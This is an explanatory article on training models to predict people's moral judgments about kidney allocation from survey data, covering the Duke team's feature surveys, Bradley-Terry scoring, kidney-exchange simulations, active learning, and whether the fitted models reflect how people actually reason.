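# Learning human moral judgments from survey data, and whether the learned models can give reasons people accept

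## Why anyone would predict moral judgments, and the kidney case

A moral judgment is a person's verdict on what someone should do in a particular case, such as which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Researchers in philosophy, psychology and computer science collect these verdicts in surveys and train computer models to predict them. Some also want to estimate what people would say if they knew the facts, thought clearly and were impartial, and they hope doctors could consult the estimate when they have to decide quickly. Kidney transplantation has been the main test case.

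The argument for the project starts from a story in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), by the philosophers Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg. A transplant surgeon told them he was woken at 3 a.m. with the news that a kidney donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney, because it was becoming less likely to work and the staff had to prepare someone for surgery. He was groggy, had no time to read charts, and presumably liked some of his patients better than others.

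The surgeon's night illustrates some of the ways moral judgment goes wrong. People lack relevant facts or forget them. They become confused when many considerations pull in both directions. Anger, disgust or fear makes them focus on a few facts, or on something that should not count at all, such as a patient's looks. They also have biases, among which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg include favouritism towards friends as well as racial prejudice. These count as errors rather than just differences of opinion because people already treat them as errors, at least in others, when they dismiss an opponent's view as the product of ignorance or prejudice. Removing such influences from a model would therefore apply people's own standard to their judgments. The argument is more convincing for ignorance than for emotion, since people disagree about when anger or pity has become excessive.

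Hospital ethics committees have more time than a surgeon deciding at night, but often not enough. Members rarely read all the files, listen to some colleagues more than others, and can fall into groupthink. Their values may also differ from those of the local community, which pays for the hospital if it is public. This is why the project surveys the general public as well as doctors.

### How a kidney reaches a patient

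Far more people need a kidney than get one. HRSA (2026), the US health agency that oversees organ transplantation, counted 95,492 people waiting for a kidney on July 30, 2026. Surgeons transplanted 27,574 in all of 2025. Dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood, keeps many but not all patients alive while they wait. Lentine, Smith and colleagues, in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, record that 3,743 candidates left the adult list in 2024 because they died, and 4,901 because they had become too sick for a transplant.

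Roughly three quarters of transplanted kidneys come from people who have died, and a computer ranks the patients who might receive them. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the federal contractor that built the software, describes the procedure in *Is it really a list?* When a kidney becomes available, the program searches everyone waiting, finds the patients who match on factors such as blood type and immune system, and ranks them according to national policy. The first patient's transplant team gets the offer and has one hour to accept or decline. If it declines, the offer moves to the next patient.

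According to HRSA, the policy counts waiting time, gives children priority for the best 35% of kidneys, and helps patients whose immune systems would reject most donors' kidneys. To match long-lasting kidneys with people likely to live long, it also offers the top fifth of kidneys by expected life first to the fifth of candidates with the longest expected survival. The system estimates survival from age, time on dialysis, any earlier transplant and diabetes.

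Under that procedure no surgeon chooses among his own patients. Many kidneys also last 36 to 48 hours outside the body, according to HRSA, so minutes may matter less than the story implies. But the story resembles a practice that has grown quickly. The organisations that recover organs sometimes bypass the ranked list, often to place a kidney that might otherwise go unused, and some of these offers let the hospital choose the patient. In *AOOS Workgroup Update*, Wilkerson (2025), chair of the national working group on the practice, puts such out-of-sequence allocation at about 1% in 2019 and about 18% in 2024. The cohort study covered in ConsultantLive's *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* counted 4,595 out-of-sequence kidney transplants in 2024, or 22.6% of kidney transplants from deceased donors.

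The remaining kidneys come from living donors, who can spare one of their two. Most have a particular patient in mind, often a relative, but sometimes the donor and patient are incompatible. Kidney exchange solves this by swapping donors. In an example from HRSA's *Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program (KPDPP)*, Mary cannot donate to Carlos and Amir cannot donate to Shauna, but Mary matches Shauna and Amir matches Carlos, so both patients get a kidney. Lentine and colleagues report that exchanges produced 23.4% of the 6,419 living-donor transplants in 2024, or about 1,500.

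The answer is obvious with two pairs, but hundreds of pairs allow many possible swaps, some of which compete for the same donor. Exchanges therefore use algorithms to search through them. Two sets of swaps may save different people but the same number of them. The algorithm has to pick one, so whoever wrote it has decided, deliberately or not, which patients get priority.

So on both routes, somebody has already decided which facts about a patient count. Many people in the early surveys by Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's team also wanted to consider how many dependents the patient has, whether the patient has a record of violent crime, and whether the patient's own behaviour caused the disease. HRSA's account of the policy for kidneys from deceased donors mentions none of these. Other people think it unfair to hold a criminal record or past drinking against someone who needs a kidney.

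### Learning from answered cases

The project uses supervised learning, which means fitting a model to examples with known answers so that it can predict the answers to new ones. *AI Methods in Bioethics* (Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer, 2020) gives a typical example. Patient A is 34, has two dependents and has a history of three alcoholic drinks a day. Patient B is 46, has one dependent and has no history of drinking. A survey participant chooses which patient should get the kidney. The patients' ages, dependents and drinking histories are the features, which are the facts the model may use. The participant's choice, A or B, is the label, which the model learns to predict.

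The model can learn little from one answer. If a participant picks A, then youth and the extra dependent together outweighed the drinking for her, but her answer doesn't show how much each of the two contributed. A second question, in which both patients are 40, helps separate their effects. After enough questions, the program can assign each feature a number, called a weight, so that the weights together reproduce most of her choices.

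The model is tested on cases it has not seen, because a flexible enough model could reproduce old answers by memorising them. In an interview with the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded the work, Sinnott-Armstrong described the procedure with round numbers. A participant makes 30 to 50 choices, the computer fits a model to them, and the model predicts the same person's answers to ten new cases. If it gets eight right, for example, the two misses go back into the model, which is then tested on another ten cases because the first ten have become training material.

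Eight out of ten is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about one time in eighteen. Sinnott-Armstrong said that when the team tried the method on visitors to a computer science conference, it beat chance but did less well than they had hoped.

Predicting moral judgments differs from most medical uses of machine learning because the label is a person's opinion. A perfect score would show that the model agrees with that person, but not whether she was right. By contrast, a prediction that a transplanted kidney will survive five years can be checked against what happens to the kidney.

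### From principles down, from cases up

One way to put morality into a computer is to fit a model to people's answers. Another is to program in general principles and have the computer apply them to each case, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call the top-down approach. They find problems with every set of principles they consider. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm, so they give no guidance when the robot can protect a victim only by hurting the attacker. Consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results overall, requires information about everyone affected into the distant future. Taken literally, it might even imply that we should kill all humans painlessly now, since nobody would suffer afterwards. Absolute rules are easier to program, but most people reject a ban on lying that holds even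 when a lie would save a friend from a murderer.

Medical ethics mostly works with softer principles, any of which can give way to another. The best-known list, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, has four: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. This flexibility makes the list plausible to people but nearly useless to a programmer, who needs a measurable definition of justice and a way to decide which principle takes priority when two conflict. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the biggest problem is that somebody has to choose the principles, and moral theorists disagree about them.

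The US kidney allocation policy partly answers the objections to top-down systems by showing that one can run. Committees chose the factors, replaced vague words with quantities such as time on dialysis, and had a computer apply the result. But the objection about choosing still applies, because a patient can ask why the committees chose those factors and not others.

The bottom-up approach starts from cases and assumes no principles. In the version the two philosophers sketch, perhaps 1,000 participants each describe about 100 moral problems in their own words and mark which option is wrong. Each then judges about 100 of the problems others wrote. A neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable connections, learns to predict the verdicts from the descriptions alone. The philosophers call this "unsupervised", which may confuse readers who know the usual term, because the network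 does learn from human verdicts. It just isn't given a list of categories to look for.

They raise two objections. The first is that this kind of network needs a lot of data, because it can't assume which words matter and has to consider all of them, down to the difference between "a" and "the". This objection is weaker now, because large language models have already been trained on enormous amounts of text before they are given any moral survey data. The second objection, which holds up better, is that the network may predict that people will call an act wrong without revealing why they do. The patterns it relies on need not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason, and a patient who has been passed over for a kidney deserves to know why.

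They propose a hybrid in which people first say which features of a patient should count, and machine learning then works out how those features combine in their choices. The model can use age or number of dependents because participants named them, so when it favours the younger patient, a reader can find age in the model and see its effect. Learning from a short list of features also takes far less data than learning from free text. They claim only that the features correspond to a person's reasons "at least sometimes", and the model shows why she judged as she did only in those cases.

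The hybrid mostly avoids the problem of who chooses the features, but researchers still edit the list, merge answers that look alike and add features from the philosophical literature that participants did not think of. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that bias can enter here, and their remedy is to show the edited list to new participants and let them object.

### Artificial improved democracy

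They name the method "artificial improved democracy" and mean it to work well beyond kidneys, in law, business or military decisions. It has seven steps:

1. Ask ordinary people or experts to describe moral problems in the area.
2. Ask them which features of those problems matter morally.
3. Edit the features so that they are clear, do not overlap and leave no obvious gaps.
4. Write scenarios in which the features conflict, so that one favours one option and another favours its rival.
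5. Ask people to judge those scenarios. (In the kidney studies they say which patient should get the organ.)
6. Extract a model of each person's judgments.
7. Apply the model to new scenarios and improve it where it fails.

The "improved" part comes after step seven, when the researchers correct the models for ignorance, confusion and partiality. They take the target from ideal observer theory, a tradition in moral philosophy that considers how an imagined judge who is informed, rational and impartial would react. This correction is harder to check than the earlier steps, which can be compared with people's answers. In 2021 the researchers had ideas for experiments but had not tried all of them.

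A hospital could use the model to check a surgeon's judgment. Suppose the surgeon at 3 a.m. leans towards patient A. A model trained on his own answers to hundreds of earlier conflicts estimates which patient he would favour without the ignorance, confusion or bias. If the estimate matches his view, he has grounds for more confidence. Otherwise, he has a reason to stop and think, or to call the ethics committee if there is time. Schaich Borg's *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence* describes a later form of the idea, from the same group, as a "moral GPS". Users train and correct it while they are calm, and it then warns them about decisions that do not fit what it learned.

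The main benefit for a committee is saving time. In the Templeton World Charity Foundation interview, Sinnott-Armstrong gives the example of ten members with ten cases and one hour. They compare their first opinions with the computer's predictions, find two cases where these differ, and spend the hour on those. They may conclude that they had overlooked something, or that the computer was wrong, in which case their verdict becomes new training data. The risk is in the other eight cases. A model trained on the committee's past decisions may have learned its prejudices too, and if it makes the same mistake as the committee, nobody will review the case. The plan therefore depends heavily on the correction step.

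Under Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's proposal, doctors would still make the decisions, at least for the foreseeable future. They treat even a perfect prediction of what ideal judges would say as evidence about what is right rather than a definition of it, since such judges could be mistaken. Sinnott-Armstrong told his interviewer that computers will make errors too, and that the aim is to have fewer errors overall. Other researchers worry that people who rely on such a system will lose the skill of judging for themselves and fail to notice when it goes wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think these dangers are exaggerated, but they offer no data to support this.

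The proposal's value depends on whose judgment the model predicts and whether its output can justify a decision. The surgeon's model is built from the surgeon's answers and the "democracy" from the public's, while a corrected model predicts the judgments of a hypothetical judge. These judgments can differ, and so can those of different publics. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines North Carolina wanting a murder conviction to count against a patient and California not wanting it to, and he would let each state follow its own view for a while. As for justification, a hospital could tell the patient who did not get the kidney that, according to the model, most people would have chosen the other patient because she was younger. Even if that explained the decision accurately, he could still ask what makes it fair.

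## Turning survey answers into features and weights

Sinnott-Armstrong's team at Duke University first ran the full kidney procedure in 2016 and 2017. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, asked one group of people which facts about a patient should count and another group to choose between patients. They then fitted scores to the choices and used them in a simulated kidney exchange. They call this a proof of concept and do not recommend using the scores on real patients. But later researchers have reused the method and data, and the raw counts are public, so anyone can check how well the scores match people's choices.

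### Which facts people say should count

One hundred workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, read a short description of the kidney waiting list. They imagined a country writing a new policy for it, and listed four factors that the policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories. They discarded factors that the US algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility, and categories that more people wanted to exclude than include. Eight remained:

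| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health behaviour (such as diet and drug use) | 53 | 5 |
| General health (unrelated to the kidney disease) | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

Only the top three features went into the next survey, because support dropped from 44 people for the third, general health, to 18 for the fourth. The short list also kept the survey manageable. Three features with two possible values each describe eight kinds of patient, which make 28 pairs. Adding a fourth feature would have made 16 kinds of patient and 120 pairs.

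The counts show what came to people's minds, which may differ from what they would accept. Participants mentioned criminal record only 13 times. Freedman and colleagues suggest that perhaps 30 participants would have said it should count if asked directly, since few people think of crime when the question is about health policy. The same could be true of dependents, so the cut-off may have removed facts that many participants cared about.

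Age has the opposite problem, because the survey used it as an example. The thesis behind the article, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (Freedman, 2017), reprints the questionnaire. Participants read that someone who thought the policy should take age into account would write "age" in one of the boxes. The team wanted to show the kind of answer it wanted, and expected little distortion because age had been a common answer in informal trials. The question about what should not count used the same example, so the hint probably raised both the number of people who wanted age included and the number who wanted it excluded. It could explain why 90 answers mentioned age, but not so easily why the first group was eight times as large as the second.

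Interviewers can reduce both problems by asking about features twice. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of kidney allocation, they first asked an open-ended question about which features should and should not count. They then named further features one at a time and asked for an opinion on each.

### What later surveys found

The Duke team's later surveys covered more features. In the preliminary results that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report, almost everyone agreed on counting urgency, waiting time, the chance of a successful transplant, age, current health, life expectancy and quality of life afterwards. Most people also wanted to count smoking, drinking and drug use, even when these occurred before the diagnosis. The vast majority rejected race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth and reliance on government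 assistance. Mental health, criminal records and dependents were more controversial.

Even a feature that participants think should count can be ambiguous. A participant who wants age to count may care about age itself, or may treat it as a sign of how long the patient will live. Researchers have to vary life expectancy separately from age to tell which. If participants reject a feature such as race, leaving it out of the descriptions stops a model from learning to use it directly, but another feature may act as a proxy for it.

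A British study of who should get ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic shows how much the results depend on the form of the question. In *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* (Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2022), 525 people answered an open-ended question about which features should count, and 505 others rated 30 features from −3 (strongly against giving the patient the ventilator) to +3 (strongly in favour). Only 3% of the first group mentioned pregnancy, but 86% of the second group said it should count in a patient's favour.

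The reverse was true of age. In the open survey 81% named it, though age was again the example in the instructions. Most of their explanations were medical, such as life expectancy or the prospect of recovery. But in the rating survey, being the older of two patients scored an average of only +0.47. This means that participants leaned slightly towards the older patient, which is surprising because participants in the kidney study strongly favoured the younger one. The number of people who say that age matters therefore doesn't show how much it matters to them, or whether they favour older or younger patients.

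How researchers edit features also changes the result. In the open survey, 24 people wanted criminal history to count and 28 said it should not. Chan and colleagues suspected that the two groups had different crimes in mind, so they split the feature for the rating survey. Violent crime then scored −0.65, the lowest of the 30 features, while serious non-violent crime scored −0.03, which was not significantly different from neutral.

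Ten people in the open survey refused to name any feature that should count. Five of them said that picking one at all was unfair or discriminatory. Chan and colleagues think more people might have refused if the survey had invited them to consider that option. A model built from features cannot represent this view, except perhaps by giving every feature a weight of zero.

Chan and colleagues also compared the public's answers with the British Medical Association's guidance for doctors. Both emphasised medical benefit and rejected discrimination by race or gender. But the guidance rules out considering age in itself, does not penalise violent crime or needless risk-taking, and does not list having dependents as a relevant feature, though 57% of the public counted it in a patient's favour. The public was less consistent about medical benefit: 51% counted a low chance of survival against a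 patient, but 28% counted it in the patient's favour, perhaps because they wanted to help whoever was in most danger.

This compares the public with a professional body's document, which may not match what individual doctors think. None of these surveys reports separate results for patients and clinicians, so it is unclear how far those groups differ from the public or each other. Freedman and colleagues expect expertise to help with some features more than others. A doctor knows the prognosis for someone whose skin cancer is in remission, but medical training does not seem especially useful for deciding how much a patient's small children should count.

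### Twenty-eight choices

According to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, people seem better at saying which features matter than at saying how much weight each should have when features conflict. The kidney study therefore inferred the weights from people's choices between patients.

A new group of 289 Mechanical Turk workers took this second survey. Every patient was either 30 or 70 years old, drank either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. The team specified drinking before diagnosis because drinking afterwards disqualifies a patient from the waiting list. Each participant saw all 28 pairs in random order and chose who should get the only kidney, giving 8,092 answers in total. Half the participants saw the two patients in each pair in the reverse order, which barely changed the scores.

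Using two values per feature keeps the survey simple but limits what the weights mean. The weight for age is the weight for being 70 instead of 30, so we can't be certain how it applies to a patient of 50. The sample was also unrepresentative. According to Freedman's thesis, almost half of the participants were between 26 and 35, and almost three quarters were white.

Most of the questions were also easy. In 19 of the 28 pairs, one patient was younger, drank less or was healthier, and was no worse in any other respect. According to the counts in the thesis, participants chose that patient 94% of the time. In the other nine pairs, each patient was better in some respect, and the more popular patient got 70% of the choices on average. A model can therefore score well overall on this survey without being good at predicting how people resolve moral conflicts.

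### From choices to scores

The team estimated the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Here the players are the kinds of patient, and a patient wins when a participant chooses them. Each patient *i* has a positive score *p*, and the chance that a participant chooses patient *i* over patient *j* is:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

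If one patient's score is three times another's, the model predicts that three out of four participants will choose the patient with the higher score. Only the ratios between scores affect the predictions, so the team scaled the scores to make the highest equal to 1.

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the model with three patients, *a*, *b* and *c*, and 100 participants for each pair. Suppose 63 choose *a* over *b*, 72 choose *a* over *c*, and 58 choose *b* over *c*. The scores that make these results most likely are 1.00 for *a*, 0.57 for *b* and 0.40 for *c*. From these scores the model predicts 64, 71 and 59. The match is not exact because the model has only two free numbers to fit three results. Raising *b*'s score slightly would bring the 64 closer to 63 but push the 59 further from 58.

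The program can estimate a separate score for each of the eight kinds of patient, or it can build the scores from the three features. To build them, let *x* list a patient's features, with a 1 for being 70, for heavy drinking and for past cancer, and a 0 otherwise. Let *β* list the weights. The logarithm of a patient's score is the sum of the weights that apply to that patient, and the formula becomes:

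$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \cdot (x_i - x_j)}}$$

Statisticians call this logistic regression. It uses only the differences between the two patients, so if both are 70, age has no effect on the prediction.

Adding a weight to the logarithm of a score multiplies the score itself. A 30-year-old light drinker with no other health problem has a score of 1. Being 70 multiplies the score by about 0.089 (a weight of −2.42), heavy drinking by 0.132 (−2.03) and past cancer by 0.291 (−1.23). For these values, age has the largest effect and cancer the smallest. A 30-year-old heavy drinker with past cancer has a score of 0.132 × 0.291, or about 0.038. The table shows both sets of scores and how often participants chose each patient across all the pairs.

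| Patient | Chosen | Separate score | Score from features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, no cancer | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, past cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, no cancer | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, light drinker, no cancer | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, past cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, past cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
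| 70, heavy drinker, no cancer | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, heavy drinker, past cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The last column differs from the published article's, which appears to contain a misprint. The article lists the patients by popularity but seems to list the feature-based scores by identification number, which puts several scores next to the wrong patient. For example, it gives 0.038 to the 70-year-old light drinker without cancer, although 0.038 is the product of the factors for heavy drinking and cancer. In the order shown here, every score equals the product of its factors. The misprint did not affect the simulations, which used the separate scores.

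### Where the model goes wrong

The feature-based scores can predict a choice in which the features conflict. Suppose one patient is 70, rarely drinks and has no other health problem, which gives a score of 0.089. The other is 30, drank heavily and has had cancer, which gives 0.038. The model predicts that about 70% of participants will choose the older patient, since 0.089 / (0.089 + 0.038) ≈ 0.70. The logistic formula gives the same answer. The older patient's weights add up to −2.42 and the younger patient's to −3.26, a difference of 0.84, and 1 / (1 + e^−0.84) ≈ 0.70.

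The survey included this pair, and the prediction is wrong. According to the counts in the thesis, 138 participants chose the older patient and 151 chose the younger one, so the older patient got 48%, not the predicted 70%. Using the separate scores gives 66%, which is only slightly closer.

The other conflicts suggest that this was not just chance. In six of the nine, one feature favours each patient, and the feature-based predictions are within four percentage points of the actual results. In the remaining three, two features favour one patient and one favours the other, and the model overestimates support for the patient with two advantages every time. For instance, it predicts that 84% will choose a 30-year-old heavy drinker without cancer over a 70-year-old light drinker with past cancer, but only 68% did.

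One possible explanation is that participants disagreed. If some cared mostly about age and others mostly about drinking, a single set of weights would describe neither group well. Another explanation is that many participants looked at one feature and ignored the others, a shortcut that a sum of weights cannot reproduce. The total counts do not show which explanation is right, because they combine everyone's answers.

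### Using the scores to break ties

To use the scores, the team had to fit them into the algorithm that arranges swaps. This algorithm draws an arrow from one patient-donor pair to another if the first pair's donor could give a kidney to the second pair's patient, and a closed loop of arrows is a possible swap. Surgeons perform all the operations in a loop at the same time so no donor can back out after their own patient has received one. This usually limits a loop to between two and four pairs.

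Freedman and colleagues' algorithm runs in two stages. It first ignores the scores and finds the largest number of patients that any set of swaps can help, which they call *Q*. It then searches for the set with the highest total score among those that still help *Q* patients:

$$\max \sum_{c} \Big(\sum_{v \in c} w_v\Big)\, x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c \ni v} x_c \le 1 \ \text{ for every pair } v, \qquad \sum_{c} |c|\, x_c \ge Q$$

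Here *x* is 1 if the algorithm uses loop *c* and 0 otherwise, *w* is the score of the patient in pair *v*, and |*c*| is the number of pairs in the loop. One constraint stops a pair from joining two loops, and the other keeps the total number of transplants from falling.

Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B. Two other pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair can swap with either of them but not with both, so one type B patient misses out, and the algorithm uses the scores to choose which. But it never uses the scores to help two high-scoring patients instead of three low-scoring ones.

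The team imposed this limit because the survey never asked about different numbers of patients. The top patient's score is more than four times the next one's, so about four in five participants can be expected to choose the top patient, but this doesn't mean that saving that patient is four times as important. To learn about such trade-offs, researchers can ask people to compare whole policies. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), stakeholders compare policies on six measures, including the years of life gained per transplant, the share of waiting patients who survive a year, and the transplant rate for socioeconomically disadvantaged patients. The weights then show what people want a policy to achieve rather than which of two patients they would pick.

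Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with the scores and 20 times without. Half of the simulated matches fell through, since real ones often fail for medical or practical reasons. Both versions matched about 61.7% of pairs. Every kind of patient had roughly the same chance of a match without the scores, but with them the algorithm matched the highest-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones.

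Almost all of the difference came from pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. A type O patient can receive a kidney only from a type O donor, and a type AB donor can give only to a type AB patient. Pairs with other blood types found a match at similarly high rates under both versions, so their scores hardly mattered. Being a 70-year-old heavy drinker could therefore greatly reduce a patient's chance of a match, but only if the pair's blood types were hard to match.

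The size of the scores made little difference either. The team replaced them with nearly equal numbers in the same order, falling in steps of 0.001 from 1 for the top patient to 0.993 for the last, and got almost the same matches. This would be expected if most ties come down to a choice between two patients, because then only their order matters. Size can matter when the choice is between groups. With the original scores, helping the top and bottom patients together beats helping the second and third, by 1.003 to 0.339, but with the nearly equal numbers it loses, by 1.993 to 1.997. The simulations suggest that such cases were rare or had little effect.

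These results mean that the scores need only be in the right order, but one part of that order is doubtful. The scores place the 70-year-old light drinker without cancer above the 30-year-old heavy drinker with past cancer. In a tie between those two, the algorithm would choose the older patient every time, although slightly more participants chose the younger. The team tried several other sets of scores, but all kept the same order.

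### A model for each person or group

Researchers can fit the same logistic formula to one person's answers to estimate that person's own weights, as they would to model the surgeon's judgments. However, 28 answers are not many, and very consistent answers can make the best estimate of a weight infinite. For example, if someone always chose the younger patient when the ages differed, a larger weight for age would always fit their answers better. Statisticians can prevent this by penalising very large weights, or by using other people's answers to estimate a plausible weight.

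*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) applied the second remedy to the same 289 people's answers. The model assumes that each person has their own weights, which follow a bell curve across the population. For any given set of weights, the chance that a participant gives all 28 of their answers is the product of 28 logistic probabilities. The program averages this chance over the bell curve and searches for the average weights and the spread that best explain everyone's answers. Because it keeps each participant's answers together, it can also learn how the weights are related. For example, it might find that people who care a lot about age tend to care less about drinking.

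In Freedman's simulated exchange, the algorithm drew a new set of weights from the bell curve for every pair that joined and used them to rank the patients who might receive that donor's kidney. The measure of success was the actual recipient's place in this ranking of the eight kinds of patient, where 1 is best. The median rank was 3.24 with the drawn weights, 3.66 with the single set of scores and 4.06 with no scores.

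Part of this improvement is built into the test, because the same drawn weights guided the matching and measured its success. The effect on patients is more informative. With the single set of scores, the top-scoring patients almost always got a match. The drawn weights sometimes put another kind of patient first, as some participants had, so minority views had some influence on who got a kidney. Whether it is fair to let a random draw decide whose view applies is a separate policy question.

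Researchers can also fit a model to a group, such as doctors or the residents of one state. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) develops a method for learning both individual and group preferences about kidney allocation. The method involves questioning people repeatedly over time so that the models are more likely to capture deeply held views rather than passing ones.

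### Choosing the next question

Modeling one person requires many answers from them, especially if patients differ in more than three ways. Later kidney surveys have described patients with numbers, such as weekly working hours, years of life gained, elderly dependents and years of waiting. Four features with ten possible values each would produce 10,000 kinds of patient and about 50 million pairs. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose asking only about the conflicts that provide the most information.

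Active learning automatically chooses each question based on the earlier answers. If a participant has repeatedly chosen a younger patient over an older one, another question of the same kind will add little information. A question in which the older patient has three more dependents could show how much age matters to that participant compared with dependents.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested whether active learning works when people's moral judgments are less orderly than the method assumes. They compared two kinds of active learning against choosing questions at random. One asks about the pair closest to the boundary between the model's two possible predictions. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks the range of preferences that could explain the answers so far and asks the question expected to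 narrow that range the most.

In each test, Keswani and colleagues simulated 50 people who had random weights for 3 to 15 features and answered 5 to 50 questions. They checked the resulting models on 1,000 new pairs. Both kinds of active learning produced more accurate models than random questions did, as long as the simulated people kept the same weights.

The advantage was less reliable when the simulated people changed their minds partway through. With five features, the Bayesian method still did well. In one test, people stopped using all but their most important feature after ten questions, and the Bayesian method was beating random questions again within about ten more. But with ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both kinds of active learning did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse. Their early questions targeted preferences that the person no longer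 had, and the old answers continued to influence which questions came next.

Active learning also helped less when the model was wrong about how people decide, and the benefit shrank as the mismatch grew. Some simulated people followed if-then rules, such as giving priority to anyone over 50 regardless of exact age. Others gave a feature more weight when another feature was present, as someone might care more about dependents if the patient is young. Others used facts that the model did not have. A linear model, which adds up weighted features, cannot represent such people accurately, so the program selected questions that would have been informative about a different kind of person.

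The effect of inconsistent answers depended on their cause. Some simulated people had fixed weights but made mistakes, mostly when the two patients were almost equally good. For these people, the Bayesian method still worked better than asking random questions, even when they made many mistakes. For others, the weights changed from one question to the next, and active learning had almost no advantage.

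These simulations show how active learning can fail, but not how often it would with real people. There is some reason for concern, because people's answers vary more when they find a case difficult, and a program that asks about the pairs it is least sure of will probably choose many difficult cases. Choosing questions at random wastes some of a participant's time but doesn't depend on the model being right.

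Keswani and colleagues suggest several improvements, such as having a program give less weight to a person's early answers, or consider if-then rules and combinations of features as well as simple sums. Most of these changes require researchers to know beforehand how people's judgments depart from the usual assumptions, which they can learn only by studying how people decide.

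## Whether the fitted models decide the way people do

A model of someone's moral judgments can match the person's verdicts, and it can also reach them by the same steps. Researchers usually test only whether the verdicts match. That may be enough for a committee that only wants to know which cases to discuss. But a patient who asks why he didn't get a kidney wants to know which facts counted and how. Anyone who answers him from the model's weights assumes that the model uses those facts the same way as the person whose judgments it was fitted to.

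A model's agreement with people's verdicts is weak evidence that it decides the way they do, because very different models can fit the same answers. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) discusses this problem, which the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect. Two analysts can fit different models to the same data, find that both pass the usual tests, and draw conflicting conclusions about what produced the data.

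Centaur, a model of human choice, shows that a model can predict people's choices well without reaching them the way people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) further trained a language model on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments they compared. In one task, some people plan two steps ahead while others repeat whatever was rewarded last time, and Centaur's simulated choices showed the same mixture. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique, accepts that the pattern matches but gives Centaur a score of zero for planning, because it has no explicit mechanism for working out what a first choice leads to.

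### How people explain their choices

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews with 20 US adults, held between January and July 2024 to learn what steps people take in reaching a decision. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee as a member of the community. They chose between two patients three times, explaining each choice. The profiles gave the years of life each patient would gain, dependents, obesity, weekly working hours, years on the waiting list and serious past crimes. The first choice set two features that the participant cared about against each other. The other two choices were the same for everyone and came from an earlier study, in which many people had answered them differently on different occasions. In the interviews, 14 of the 20 participants chose patient A in one of these and 12 did in the other.

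Ten participants used thresholds or treated a feature in some other non-linear way. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. One said the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Four counted waiting time only when it was between five and ten years. The interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, so a different briefing might have produced a different threshold.

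Participants also simplified the choice by ignoring some information. Most ignored working hours, and seven ignored differences that seemed small. One dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time and decided by a five-year difference in life expectancy. Others counted the points in each patient's favour. One gave patient A three points, for dependents, years of life and normal weight, and patient B two, for working hours and waiting time, but added that dependents and years of life counted for more. For two participants, the importance of child dependents varied with the age of the children or the patient.

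Psychologists call such shortcuts heuristics, meaning strategies that ignore some information to make a decision easier or faster. A heuristic is not always a mistake. If someone believes on reflection that one bereaved child matters as much as two, the threshold is part of their moral view. Someone else may ignore a feature to get a distressing choice over with. A model that corrects for confusion would need to keep the first shortcut and remove the second, but both can produce the same answers.

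Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. One had called working hours irrelevant, but then began using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some said more information might change their decision.

These explanations are imperfect evidence of how people decide. Participants may have left out considerations that influenced them, and having to explain a choice may change how someone makes it. When the interviewers showed them five possible strategies, many said that adding up weighted features was closest to their own, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Some also confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy. The study had only 20 participants making three choices each, so it can show that these shortcuts occur but not how common they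 are.

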